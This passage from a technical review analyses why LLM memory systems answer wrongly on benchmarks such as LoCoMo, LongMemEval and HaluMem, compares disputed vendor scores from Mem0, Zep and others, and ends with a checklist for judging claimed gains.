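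The 22.1% also includes cases in which the search did return the fact but ranked it too low (3.8% of questions) or surrounded it with too much irrelevant text (4.4%). These figures depend on where the researchers set the limits. Moving the rank limit from fifth to third place raises the 3.8% to 6.3%, and moving it to ninth place lowers it to 1.7%. If a stricter comparison counted only facts that the search failed to return, the rates on answerable questions would be 12.0% for retrieval failures and 6.9% for encoding failures, a much smaller gap than in the totals.

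Some retrieval defects probably begin with how the systems update stored facts. On DynaMem-Bench, the systems answered 63.0% of repeated questions correctly before the relevant fact changed and 51.5% afterwards. The drop was largest for EverMemOS, from 63.1% to 45.5%. According to *EvalMem*, EverMemOS adds new records without replacing old ones, so its search keeps finding the outdated version.

Anyone who reuses the method should also check how it handles invented answers to unanswerable questions. The method defines a generation defect as an answer the model invents with no evidence in its input. The published judge prompt also applies this label when only the system's original answer was invented. The reported rates fit the definition better, because under the prompt almost every wrong answer to an unanswerable question would count as a generation defect.

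### Reorganizing the same notes

If the right notes are in the store but the search can't find them, making them easier to find should improve the answers. MemWiki tests this by building an extra index from a system's exported notes. It groups the notes by person, topic and event, and writes four kinds of short entries: facts, tags, summaries, and questions that a note could answer. A question entry might read "What is Nadia's current job title?" and link to the note from June.

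The system's own search then covers the notes and the index together. When it finds an index entry, it also retrieves the linked notes. A re-ranking step chooses the final ten results, at most three of which can be index entries. MemWiki has no access to the test questions or their answers.

On LoCoMo, average accuracy rose from 68.1% to 70.6%, and retrieval defects fell by 3.2 percentage points. On LongMemEval-S, accuracy rose by 2.3 points. GAM, the least accurate system on LoCoMo, gained the most there, at 4.6 points. TiMem gained only 0.3 points, which could easily be chance. It probably gained so little because it already keeps similar summaries.

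MemWiki works only from notes the systems already had, so the gain is good evidence that some wrong answers came from poor search. But most retrieval defects remained. Part of the gain may come from the new re-ranking step, which *EvalMem* does not test separately. That part is probably small, since a tags-only index used the same step and raised accuracy by just 0.6 points on average, compared with 1.5 for a facts-only index. Without the limit of three index entries, accuracy fell to 64.1%, below the original level, because index entries displaced the notes.

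No matching experiment tested better extraction, so the result shows that improving search helps, but not that it helps more than improving extraction would.

### Is extraction or retrieval the main problem?

Chen and colleagues concluded from HaluMem that answer quality depends heavily on extraction. Their evidence is that the systems that store the most gold memories also answer the most questions correctly. Across the five systems with both scores, recall and answer accuracy correlate at about 0.98 on HaluMem-Medium and 0.99 on HaluMem-Long.

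These correlations are weaker evidence than they look. On HaluMem-Medium, three of the five systems have almost the same recall and accuracy, so the result depends mainly on MemOS at the top and Memobase at the bottom. Across nine setups on LoCoMo, Yuan and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.98, but between answer accuracy and the share of retrieved notes that were relevant. Either extraction or retrieval can therefore appear decisive, depending on which one researchers measure. Chen and colleagues' benchmark could not have identified retrieval as the main problem because they did not score it. They left it out because it rarely involves generating text, and so rarely introduces hallucinations itself.

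Comparing each system's scores across HaluMem's two conversation lengths is more informative. Mem0's recall and answer accuracy both fell sharply on the longer conversations, which supports the idea that poor extraction leads to wrong answers. Supermemory's recall rose, but its answer accuracy barely changed, perhaps because the right notes were harder to find in a much larger store.

The two comparisons disagree partly because they tested different systems. Only MemOS appears in both, and it had by far the highest recall on HaluMem. Mem0, Supermemory and Memobase, which had much lower recall, were not among the seven systems in *EvalMem*. Better search is very unlikely to be the main remedy for a system that stores as little as Memobase.

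But retrieval also seems to be the main limit on LoCoMo for a system that extracts facts in the style of Mem0. Yuan and colleagues count facts that were never stored as retrieval failures, but their results allow a rough estimate of how much extraction contributes. A store of raw conversation excerpts leaves nothing out, so its retrieval failures must come from the search. With similarity search, retrieval failures affected 15.8% of questions for raw excerpts and 21.2% for extracted facts, which suggests that extraction added only about five percentage points.

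So the data must matter too. HaluMem's sessions are dense with facts, which gives a system many chances to miss one. The two benchmarks also use different standards for what counts as stored. HaluMem requires a complete match among the memory points from one session, and it counts facts that no question involves. *EvalMem* accepts a summary, or several notes that together support the fact, from anywhere in the store, and it counts a missing fact only if the system answered the related question wrongly. For MemOS, 26% of the gold memories in HaluMem-Medium were missing or incomplete, but only 8.1% of LoCoMo questions had encoding defects. The different standards would produce some of this gap even if the two stores were equally complete.

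Checking individual answers directly gives better evidence of what caused them than a correlation across five systems does. The main problem is therefore probably retrieval for systems that already store most of what users ask about, and extraction for systems that store little. A developer can find out which it is with two separate tests. The first adds the missing gold memories to the store and reruns the questions. The second uses the original store but gives the model the relevant stored notes directly. The larger rise in accuracy shows which step causes more wrong answers.

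### Errors made with the right note available

Zhao and Wu studied cases where the correct note is available but the model still answers wrongly, and they distinguish three types of error.

- The model ignores the note and gives an outdated fact from its training (up to 46% of cases).
- The model applies the note to the wrong subject. For example, it reads that Nadia is a senior researcher and gives the same title when asked about her colleague Omar. On one set of public facts, five models made this error on 5.3% to 24.3% of questions that they had answered correctly without the note.
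- The model gives a superseded value because the store contains both versions (53% of one model's answers about revised facts).

Attempts to fix these errors help show which step caused them. In a development test with 100 facts, 50 of which later changed, retiring the old versions reduced outdated answers from 50.7% to 0.7%, while the answering model and keyword search stayed the same. Most of the outdated answers therefore came from the update step, although the errors became visible only when the model answered.

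Automatically retiring old versions of a fact is harder. One model that had to decide whether a new fact replaced an old one missed 14% of true updates. Another model wrongly retired 34% of the memories in a test with many facts about each subject.

Cleaning up the store can't fix the other two types, because the notes are already correct. Zhao and Wu instead changed how the model uses them. For each note, they trained two sets of numbers to add to the model's internal state. One makes the model adopt the note when the question is about the note's subject, and the other makes it keep its own answer otherwise. Ignored notes fell to at most 1.5% for every model and dataset, and misapplied notes to between 1.2% and 7.4%. With the note removed, the adjusted model answered only 1.7% of questions correctly, no better than the unmodified model, so the adjustment did not supply the facts itself.

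These errors appear to matter less in ordinary conversations. On LoCoMo, the adjustment raised accuracy by 1.4 percentage points according to one judge, from 32.8% to 34.2%, and by 4.6 points according to another. The first judge scored the same model at 60.3% when it received the full conversation, so missing information seems to have lowered its accuracy much more than misused notes did. The seven systems in *EvalMem* show a similar pattern, with models ignoring perfect evidence on only about 2.5% of LoCoMo questions.

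### What the answer itself can reveal

A tester without access to the store can still sort errors by the content of the answer. Rajeshkanna and Sivadhanushya, in *Conversational Hallucination Drift*, use four types: commission, omission, distortion and confabulation. The system they tested, based on Qwen3-32B, answered 24.9% of the 500 questions in LongMemEval correctly. Three annotators labeled all 500 independently and agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.91.

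In the omissions, the model replied that it could not find the information. Confabulations occurred even when the correct answer was in the text given to the model. Rajeshkanna and Sivadhanushya conclude that better retrieval would reduce omissions but not eliminate confabulations.

Better retrieval probably won't fix confabulations, because the model already has the evidence. It may fix omissions, but only when the system stored the fact. If a model answers that it has no record of Nadia's promotion, the answer doesn't show whether the system failed to store the promotion or failed to retrieve it.

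Accurate systems' errors are also rarely refusals. In *Ground Truth First*, 93.9% of the most accurate system's errors were specific wrong answers rather than refusals, compared with 62.7% for the least accurate. As a system becomes more accurate, developers can learn less from its refusals, and inspecting the store and the retrieved notes becomes more important.

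## Comparing reported gains

A reported gain is the difference between two scores, and it is evidence of a better memory system only if the two tests were otherwise alike. Suppose System A scores 60% on a set of questions and System B scores 70%, but System B's developer used a stronger answering model. Part of the ten-point gap may come from that model. Published comparisons often have this problem because companies tend to tune their own system and either copy their competitors' scores or test the competing products less carefully.

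### Four LoCoMo scores for Zep

In 2025, Mem0 and Zep, two companies that sell memory systems, published conflicting results on LoCoMo. Chhikara and colleagues, who work for Mem0, reported 65.99% for Zep, 66.88% for the basic version of Mem0 and 68.44% for Mem0-Graph. Zep claimed 84% for its own system, then corrected this to 75.14% in *Lies, Damn Lies, & Statistics*, which acknowledges a calculation error in an earlier version. Hebb Mind, a competitor, lists a fourth figure for Zep, 58.44%, on its *LoCoMo* page and attributes it to a public discussion of the 84% claim in May 2025.

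| Score for Zep | Where it comes from | Questions it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 65.99% | Mem0's paper | The 1,540 answerable questions |
| 84% | Zep's original claim | Disputed; probably includes some adversarial questions |
| 58.44% | The public discussion of that claim | Apparently the 1,540 answerable questions |
| 75.14% | Zep's corrected article | The 1,540 answerable questions |

Tanguturi quotes a co-founder of Mem0, who took part in the discussion, as saying that both the correct answers and the total must come from the answerable categories. This suggests that the 84% counted correct refusals of adversarial questions as right answers but left those questions out of the total. The numbers fit this explanation. A score of 58.44% corresponds to 900 of 1,540 questions, and 84% to about 1,294. The difference of 394 would be 88% of the 446 adversarial questions, a plausible refusal rate.

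If 58.44% and 75.14% both cover the same 1,540 questions, they differ by about 257 answers. How the questions were counted can't explain that gap, so Zep must have produced different answers or graded them differently. Zep's article does not mention the lower figure.

### Each company's case

Zep's main objection is that Mem0 set up Zep's product incorrectly. Mem0 gave both speakers in LoCoMo's conversations the user role in a structure meant for one user and one assistant. Zep argues that its software would have treated them as a single person whose identity changed with every message. Mem0 also put dates in the message text instead of the field Zep provides for them. Zep also complains that Mem0 ran searches one after another instead of in parallel, which affects speed but not accuracy.

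The first two mistakes could plausibly lower accuracy. But Zep did not test the corrections one at a time, so it is unclear how much each correction contributed to the difference between 65.99% and 75.14%.

Mem0 bases its argument on the miscounted 84% and on how Zep behaved in Mem0's tests. Chhikara and colleagues found that searches often failed right after they added a conversation to Zep, but the same searches worked much better several hours later. They also measured more than 600,000 tokens in Zep's store for an average conversation of 26,000 tokens. The delay is a drawback for an assistant that has to use new information immediately, and it means that Zep's score could depend on how long the tester waits before asking the questions.

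Zep compared its corrected score with the figures in Mem0's paper, so each company had configured its own product. This is arguably fairer than having one company configure both, but the two sets of answers still came from separate experiments.

A memory system's LoCoMo score can differ widely between vendors' tests. LangMem scored 58.10% in Mem0's paper and 78.05% in a table that Memori Labs, another vendor, published later. Its score on questions about time rose from 23.43% to 86.92%, while Mem0's overall score fell from 66.88% to 62.47%. Mem0 therefore led LangMem by almost nine points in its own test but trailed it by more than 15 in Memori's. In each table, the publisher's own product scored highest among the memory systems.

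### When the whole conversation beats a memory system

The full-context baseline in Mem0's paper scored 72.90% on LoCoMo, about 4.5 percentage points more than Mem0-Graph. Zep uses this result to argue that LoCoMo is too easy because its conversations fit comfortably in a modern model's context window.

The full-context baseline processed about 26,000 tokens per question, compared with 1,764 for Mem0 and 3,616 for Mem0-Graph. Its slowest 5% of answers took at least 17.1 seconds, compared with 1.4 seconds for Mem0 and 2.6 seconds for Mem0-Graph. Chhikara and colleagues' results are good evidence that Mem0 saves time and money, but not that it improves accuracy on conversations of this length.

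A full-context baseline also helps readers compare tests that used different models. It scored 72.90% in Mem0's paper and 87.52% in the Memori table. The LoCoMo questions should be the same in both, so the difference probably comes from the models, prompts and judges. Zep scored 79.09% in the Memori table, 8.4 points below the baseline. In Mem0's paper, it scored 65.99%, a figure Zep disputes, which was 6.9 points below the baseline. Relative to the baseline, Zep did slightly worse in the Memori test, so its higher score there is not clear support for its own figure of 75.14%.

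Memory systems have a better chance of beating the full-context baseline on longer histories. In Zep's own LongMemEval test with GPT-4o, Zep scored 71.2% and the baseline 63.8%, according to Mem0's comparison of Mem0 and Zep. Zep gave the model about 1,600 tokens per question instead of 115,000.

### Mem0's 26% improvement

The summary of Mem0's paper reports a 26% improvement over OpenAI's memory feature in ChatGPT. This is a relative gain, which divides the difference by the older score:

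$$\text{absolute gain} = s_{\text{new}} - s_{\text{old}}, \qquad \text{relative gain} = \frac{s_{\text{new}} - s_{\text{old}}}{s_{\text{old}}}$$

Mem0 scored 66.88% and ChatGPT's memory scored 52.90%, an absolute gain of 13.98 percentage points and a relative gain of 26%. Mistaking the 26% for an absolute gain makes the improvement look almost twice as large. Zep's claim to outperform Mem0 by 10% is also relative, and corresponds to 6.7 points.

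Relative gains are larger when the baseline score is lower, so the choice of baseline matters. The table compares Mem0's 66.88% with four baselines from the same paper.

| Baseline | Baseline score | Absolute gain | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's memory | 52.90% | +13.98 points | +26.4% |
| Best search over raw conversation text | 60.97% | +5.91 points | +9.7% |
| Zep, as Mem0 configured it | 65.99% | +0.89 points | +1.3% |
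| Full context | 72.90% | −6.02 points | −8.3% |

The lead over Zep amounts to about 14 questions out of 1,540.

ChatGPT's memory was also an unusual baseline. OpenAI offered no way for a program to search it, so the researchers pasted each conversation into a ChatGPT session, asked for memories with dates, and later gave the model all of these memories at once. Most of the memories still lacked dates. ChatGPT's memory scored 21.71% on the 321 questions about time, compared with 55.51% for Mem0. These questions account for about seven of the 14 points in the headline gain, so about half of the gain comes from missing dates. The missing dates are a weakness of ChatGPT's memory if it usually omits them, but they could also result from pasting months of conversation between two other people into one session.

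### What else changes a score

*EvalMem* ran seven systems, changing one part of the setup at a time, and measured several effects unrelated to the design of a memory system.

| Change | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 instead of GPT-4o-mini | Average gain of 2.8 points on LoCoMo, 3.7 on DynaMem-Bench and 4.7 on LongMemEval-S |
| Each system's original embedding model instead of a shared one | Between −6.8 and +3.6 points on LoCoMo, for the six systems where it differed |
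| 20 retrieved memories instead of 10 | Average loss of 2.2 points on LoCoMo |
| A different judge | At most 0.6 points on LoCoMo |

A stronger model raises most scores by a similar amount, so it usually doesn't change the ranking. But the ranking can change when a paper compares systems that used different models. With the same model, EverMemOS beats MemOS on LoCoMo by about two points, but MemOS leads by 73.1% to 72.4% if it uses GPT-4.1 and EverMemOS uses GPT-4o-mini. Individual systems can also gain much more than average. On LongMemEval-S, the stronger model raised MemOS from 65.0% to 73.2%.

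The embedding model, or encoder, converts text into lists of numbers so that software can find notes similar in meaning to the question. Changing the encoder affected the ranking more than changing the answering model did. With a shared encoder, TiMem came first on LoCoMo and O-Mem second. When *EvalMem* used the encoders that the systems' developers had chosen, EverMemOS came first, O-Mem fell to fourth and MemBox dropped from fifth to last. The correlation between the two rankings was about 0.71, where 1 means an identical order, compared with at least 0.93 between the rankings for any two answering models on the same dataset.

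A researcher comparing ways of organizing notes should use the same encoder for all of them. A developer choosing a product should test each one as supplied, since users will get its encoder too.

Retrieving more notes makes the model more likely to receive the right one, but also adds irrelevant text. In *EvalMem*, average accuracy on LoCoMo rose from 57.9% with one note to 68.1% with eight or ten, then fell to 65.9% with 20. The search still found more of the right evidence at 20 notes, so the decline came from the answering step.

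This optimum does not apply to every setup. Zep's LoCoMo scores, as Mem0 lists them, rise steadily from 62% with its smallest retrieval setting to 83% with its largest. The largest setting uses only about 2,300 tokens, so Zep's notes may be shorter, and Zep may have used a model that copes better with irrelevant notes. The retrieval setting changed Zep's score by 21 points, far more than the 6.7 points by which Zep claimed to beat Mem0. A fair comparison should therefore give each system a similar number of tokens, or show accuracy at several settings.

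The effect of the answer prompt is harder to isolate because systems often come with their own prompts. Penfield Labs notes that LoCoMo has no standard procedure, so developers write their own prompts, sometimes use different models, and then list the scores side by side. A prompt that tells the model to guess will raise accuracy on the 1,540 answerable questions, where refusing never helps. A tester could run both systems with both prompts. If System B leads only when it uses its own prompt, the gain comes from the prompt.

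### MemReader's updates and answers

The largest reported gain on HaluMem comes from *MemReader*, published in April 2026. Its larger model, which has about four billion parameters, handles each new message by storing a fact, searching older notes to resolve a reference such as "that plan", holding an incomplete fact until the user says more, or ignoring the message. The developers first trained it on 7,000 examples produced by a Gemini model, then used reinforcement learning to reward choosing the right action and writing notes that a judge considered correct, complete and free of invented details.

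This model made 94.55% of HaluMem-Medium's updates correctly, compared with 62.11% for MemOS, the previous best. It also had the highest recall, but MemOS answered more questions correctly:

| System | Recall | Correct updates | Correct answers | Hallucinated answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MemOS | 74.07% | 62.11% | 67.23% | 15.17% |
| MemReader, small model | 88.40% | 82.69% | 59.48% | 28.38% |
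| MemReader, large model before reinforcement learning | 93.56% | 90.78% | 56.30% | 28.44% |
| MemReader, large model | 96.57% | 94.55% | 56.99% | 28.67% |

*MemReader* states that GPT-4.1-mini wrote and graded the answers on all of its benchmarks, but the figures for the six older systems in its HaluMem table were almost certainly copied from Chen and colleagues, who used GPT-4o. All 66 figures match theirs to two decimal places, which would not happen in a new run with a different model and judge. The table therefore compares MemReader under one setup with these six systems under another.

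MemReader's gain in updates is probably still mostly real. If it had updated no better than MemOS, its judge would have had to mark about 86% of the failed updates as correct to produce a score of 94.55%. That is unlikely, although a less lenient judge could still have added several points. MemReader's high recall is further evidence for the gain, because a system that stores nearly every new fact will have most of the updated versions. However, it also stored about 81% of the distractor memories.

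The lower answer accuracy is harder to interpret. GPT-4.1-mini may be worse than GPT-4o at answering from notes, or may decline to answer less often. Running MemOS with its usual extraction and GPT-4.1-mini as the answering model would show whether the answering model is responsible. Without that result, the ten-point drop from MemOS does not show that MemReader's notes are worse.

The three MemReader models are easier to compare with each other because they were tested with the same answering model and judge. The large model's share of correct updates was 12 percentage points higher than the small model's, but its share of correct answers was 2.5 points lower. One possible reason for the lower answer score is that the large model also stored more distractors, which gave the answering model more false notes to use.

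On LoCoMo, *MemReader* reports 81.42% for its large model and 78.70% for MemOS with GPT-4o-mini as the extraction model. That is a gain of 2.7 points, compared with 32 for updates on HaluMem. The LoCoMo comparison looks more closely matched, because the change is in the model that extracts the notes.

### When a benchmark's authors also build a competitor

MemOS led the original HaluMem results, and its developer, MemTensor, employs several of the people who created the benchmark. MemReader, which is now part of MemOS, has since reported higher extraction and update scores, and four of its six authors also worked on HaluMem.

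This can happen without anyone manipulating the results. Developers may design both their memory system and their test around the abilities they consider important. They also know how to configure their own system but can easily make mistakes with someone else's, as Zep says happened in Mem0's test. HaluMem does include results that are unfavorable to MemOS, such as the lowest resistance to false details.

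HaluMem's code and data are public, so competitors can correct the settings for their own product, replace the judge, or check whether the gold memories favor one style of note. This reduces the problem only if someone does the work. A paper that copies the original table, as *MemReader* does, makes the scores look better established without retesting them.

Results from other researchers are a useful check. *EvalMem*, whose authors work at three Chinese universities and the phone maker vivo, ranked MemOS fourth of seven systems on LoCoMo, sixth on LongMemEval-S and third on DynaMem-Bench. These rankings don't contradict HaluMem's, because MemOS is the only system in both studies. The MemOS scores are more informative. On LongMemEval, MemOS scored 77.8% in the *MemReader* paper, compared with 65.0% in *EvalMem* with GPT-4o-mini and 73.2% with GPT-4.1. Different models and encoders could explain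 some of this gap, and the developers' better knowledge of their own product may explain some of the rest. EverMemOS, which MemTensor does not develop, scored nearly the same in both papers (83.0% and 82.6%).

### Scores above 90% and failed reproductions

Several vendors now report scores above 90% on LoCoMo or LongMemEval. The table combines the figures in Mem0's *LoCoMo, LongMemEval & BEAM Leaderboard* (2026) with those that the vendors Zep and CortexDB publish for their own products.

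| System | LoCoMo | LongMemEval |
|---|---|---|
| ZeroMemory | 96.1% | Not listed |
| Zep | 94.7% | 90.2% |
| Mem0 | 92.5% | 94.4% |
| ByteRover | 92.2% or 96.1% | 92.8% |
| CortexDB | Not listed | 93.8% |

All of these scores are the vendors' own, and Mem0 warns that they come from different models, judges and retrieval settings. ByteRover has published two different LoCoMo scores for itself. Very few questions can also change the ranking. CortexDB claimed first place on LongMemEval with a lead of two questions out of 500 over Mem0, which had scored 93.4% at the time.

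The LoCoMo scores of 94.7% and 96.1% are also suspicious because LoCoMo's answer key contains errors, so a flawless system graded by a perfect judge would score only about 93.6%.

A vendor may also list its own newest score next to an older one for a competitor. Mem0's leaderboard lists Zep at 71.2% on LongMemEval, the result with GPT-4o, while Zep now reports 90.2%. For LoCoMo, the leaderboard cites scores of 75.1% for Zep and 66.9% for Mem0 as third-party test results from ByteRover. These match the 75.14% in Zep's article and the 66.88% in Mem0's paper, so ByteRover probably copied them rather than confirming them independently.

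Other developers have tried and failed to reproduce some published results. Tanguturi lists three such reports about Mem0's LoCoMo scores, one from May 2025 and two from January 2026. In one of the January 2026 cases, according to Hebb Mind, the user ran Mem0's own evaluation with GPT-4o-mini and got about 20%. The Memori table and *MemReader* both give Mem0 more than 60%, so a score that low suggests a technical fault somewhere in the test. Penfield Labs also lists a failed attempt to reproduce results for EverMemOS.

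A reproduction can fail even if the original score was correct, because the software, models or default settings may have changed. AutoMem notes that its default judge is specified as "gpt-4o", a name that OpenAI can redirect to a newer version of the model. The same script could then give a different score a few months later. AutoMem recommends specifying a dated version instead.

Some results also depend on software that outsiders can't inspect. Mem0 states that its scores come from its paid platform, which has optimizations the open-source version lacks, and that open-source users should not expect identical numbers. Developers who plan to use the open-source version should therefore test it themselves.

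### A checklist for a claimed gain

Mem0's leaderboard page reports that a new memory algorithm raised its LoCoMo score from 71.4% to 92.5%. The following checks suggest that the current product answers more questions correctly than the old one, but they don't show how much of the gain comes from the algorithm.

1. **Find out which questions count.** The score covers LoCoMo's 1,540 answerable questions, so it contains no information about refusals. Category names need checking too. The category averages in Mem0's 2025 paper produce its overall scores only if "open-domain" refers to the group of 841 questions, while those in its April 2026 results work only if the name refers to the group of 96. An apparent rise in Mem0's open-domain score, from 72.93% to 76.0%, therefore compares different questions.

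2. **Convert the gain to percentage points.** The gain is 21.1 points, or about 30% in relative terms.

3. **Identify the older score.** The 71.4% matches neither of the scores in the 2025 paper, 66.88% and 68.44%. It may come from a later version of Mem0 or from a new run with other models. The leaderboard page describes it only as the previous version's score.

4. **Compare the setups.** The page does not state whether the old version used the same answering model, prompt and judge. The new version can retrieve up to 200 notes and gives the model about 7,000 tokens per question. In the 2025 paper, Mem0 used 1,764. If the 71.4% came from a similarly small amount of text, some of the gain could come from giving the model more to read.

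5. **Look for a full-context baseline.** The leaderboard gives no full-context score from the same test. The 87.52% in the Memori table suggests that a good model could get most of the way to 92.5% without any memory system, although that test used a different setup. Mem0's 7,000 tokens are also more than a quarter of an average LoCoMo conversation, so the model already sees much of the text.

6. **Compare the gain with the likely error.** Mem0 estimates that inconsistent judging can move a score by about one point, and the choice of questions adds more uncertainty. A gain of 21 points is much too large to be chance. The two points between Mem0 and Zep are not.

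7. **Check who ran the test and whether others can repeat it.** Mem0 tested its own product, but it has published the evaluation code. An outside tester could run the old and new versions with the same models and the same number of tokens, which would answer most of the questions in steps 3 to 5.

8. **Decide whether the score measures the fault in question.** LoCoMo does not test changed facts, and the new algorithm never changes or deletes a stored note. Nadia's old job title would stay in the store next to the new one. Mem0 acknowledges that this can bring up an outdated fact alongside the current one. Its LongMemEval score for changed facts fell from 96.2% in its April 2026 results to 93.6% on the leaderboard, while its overall score rose from 93.4% to 94.4%. A developer who is worried about outdated notes would need to inspect the store or run an update test such as HaluMem's.
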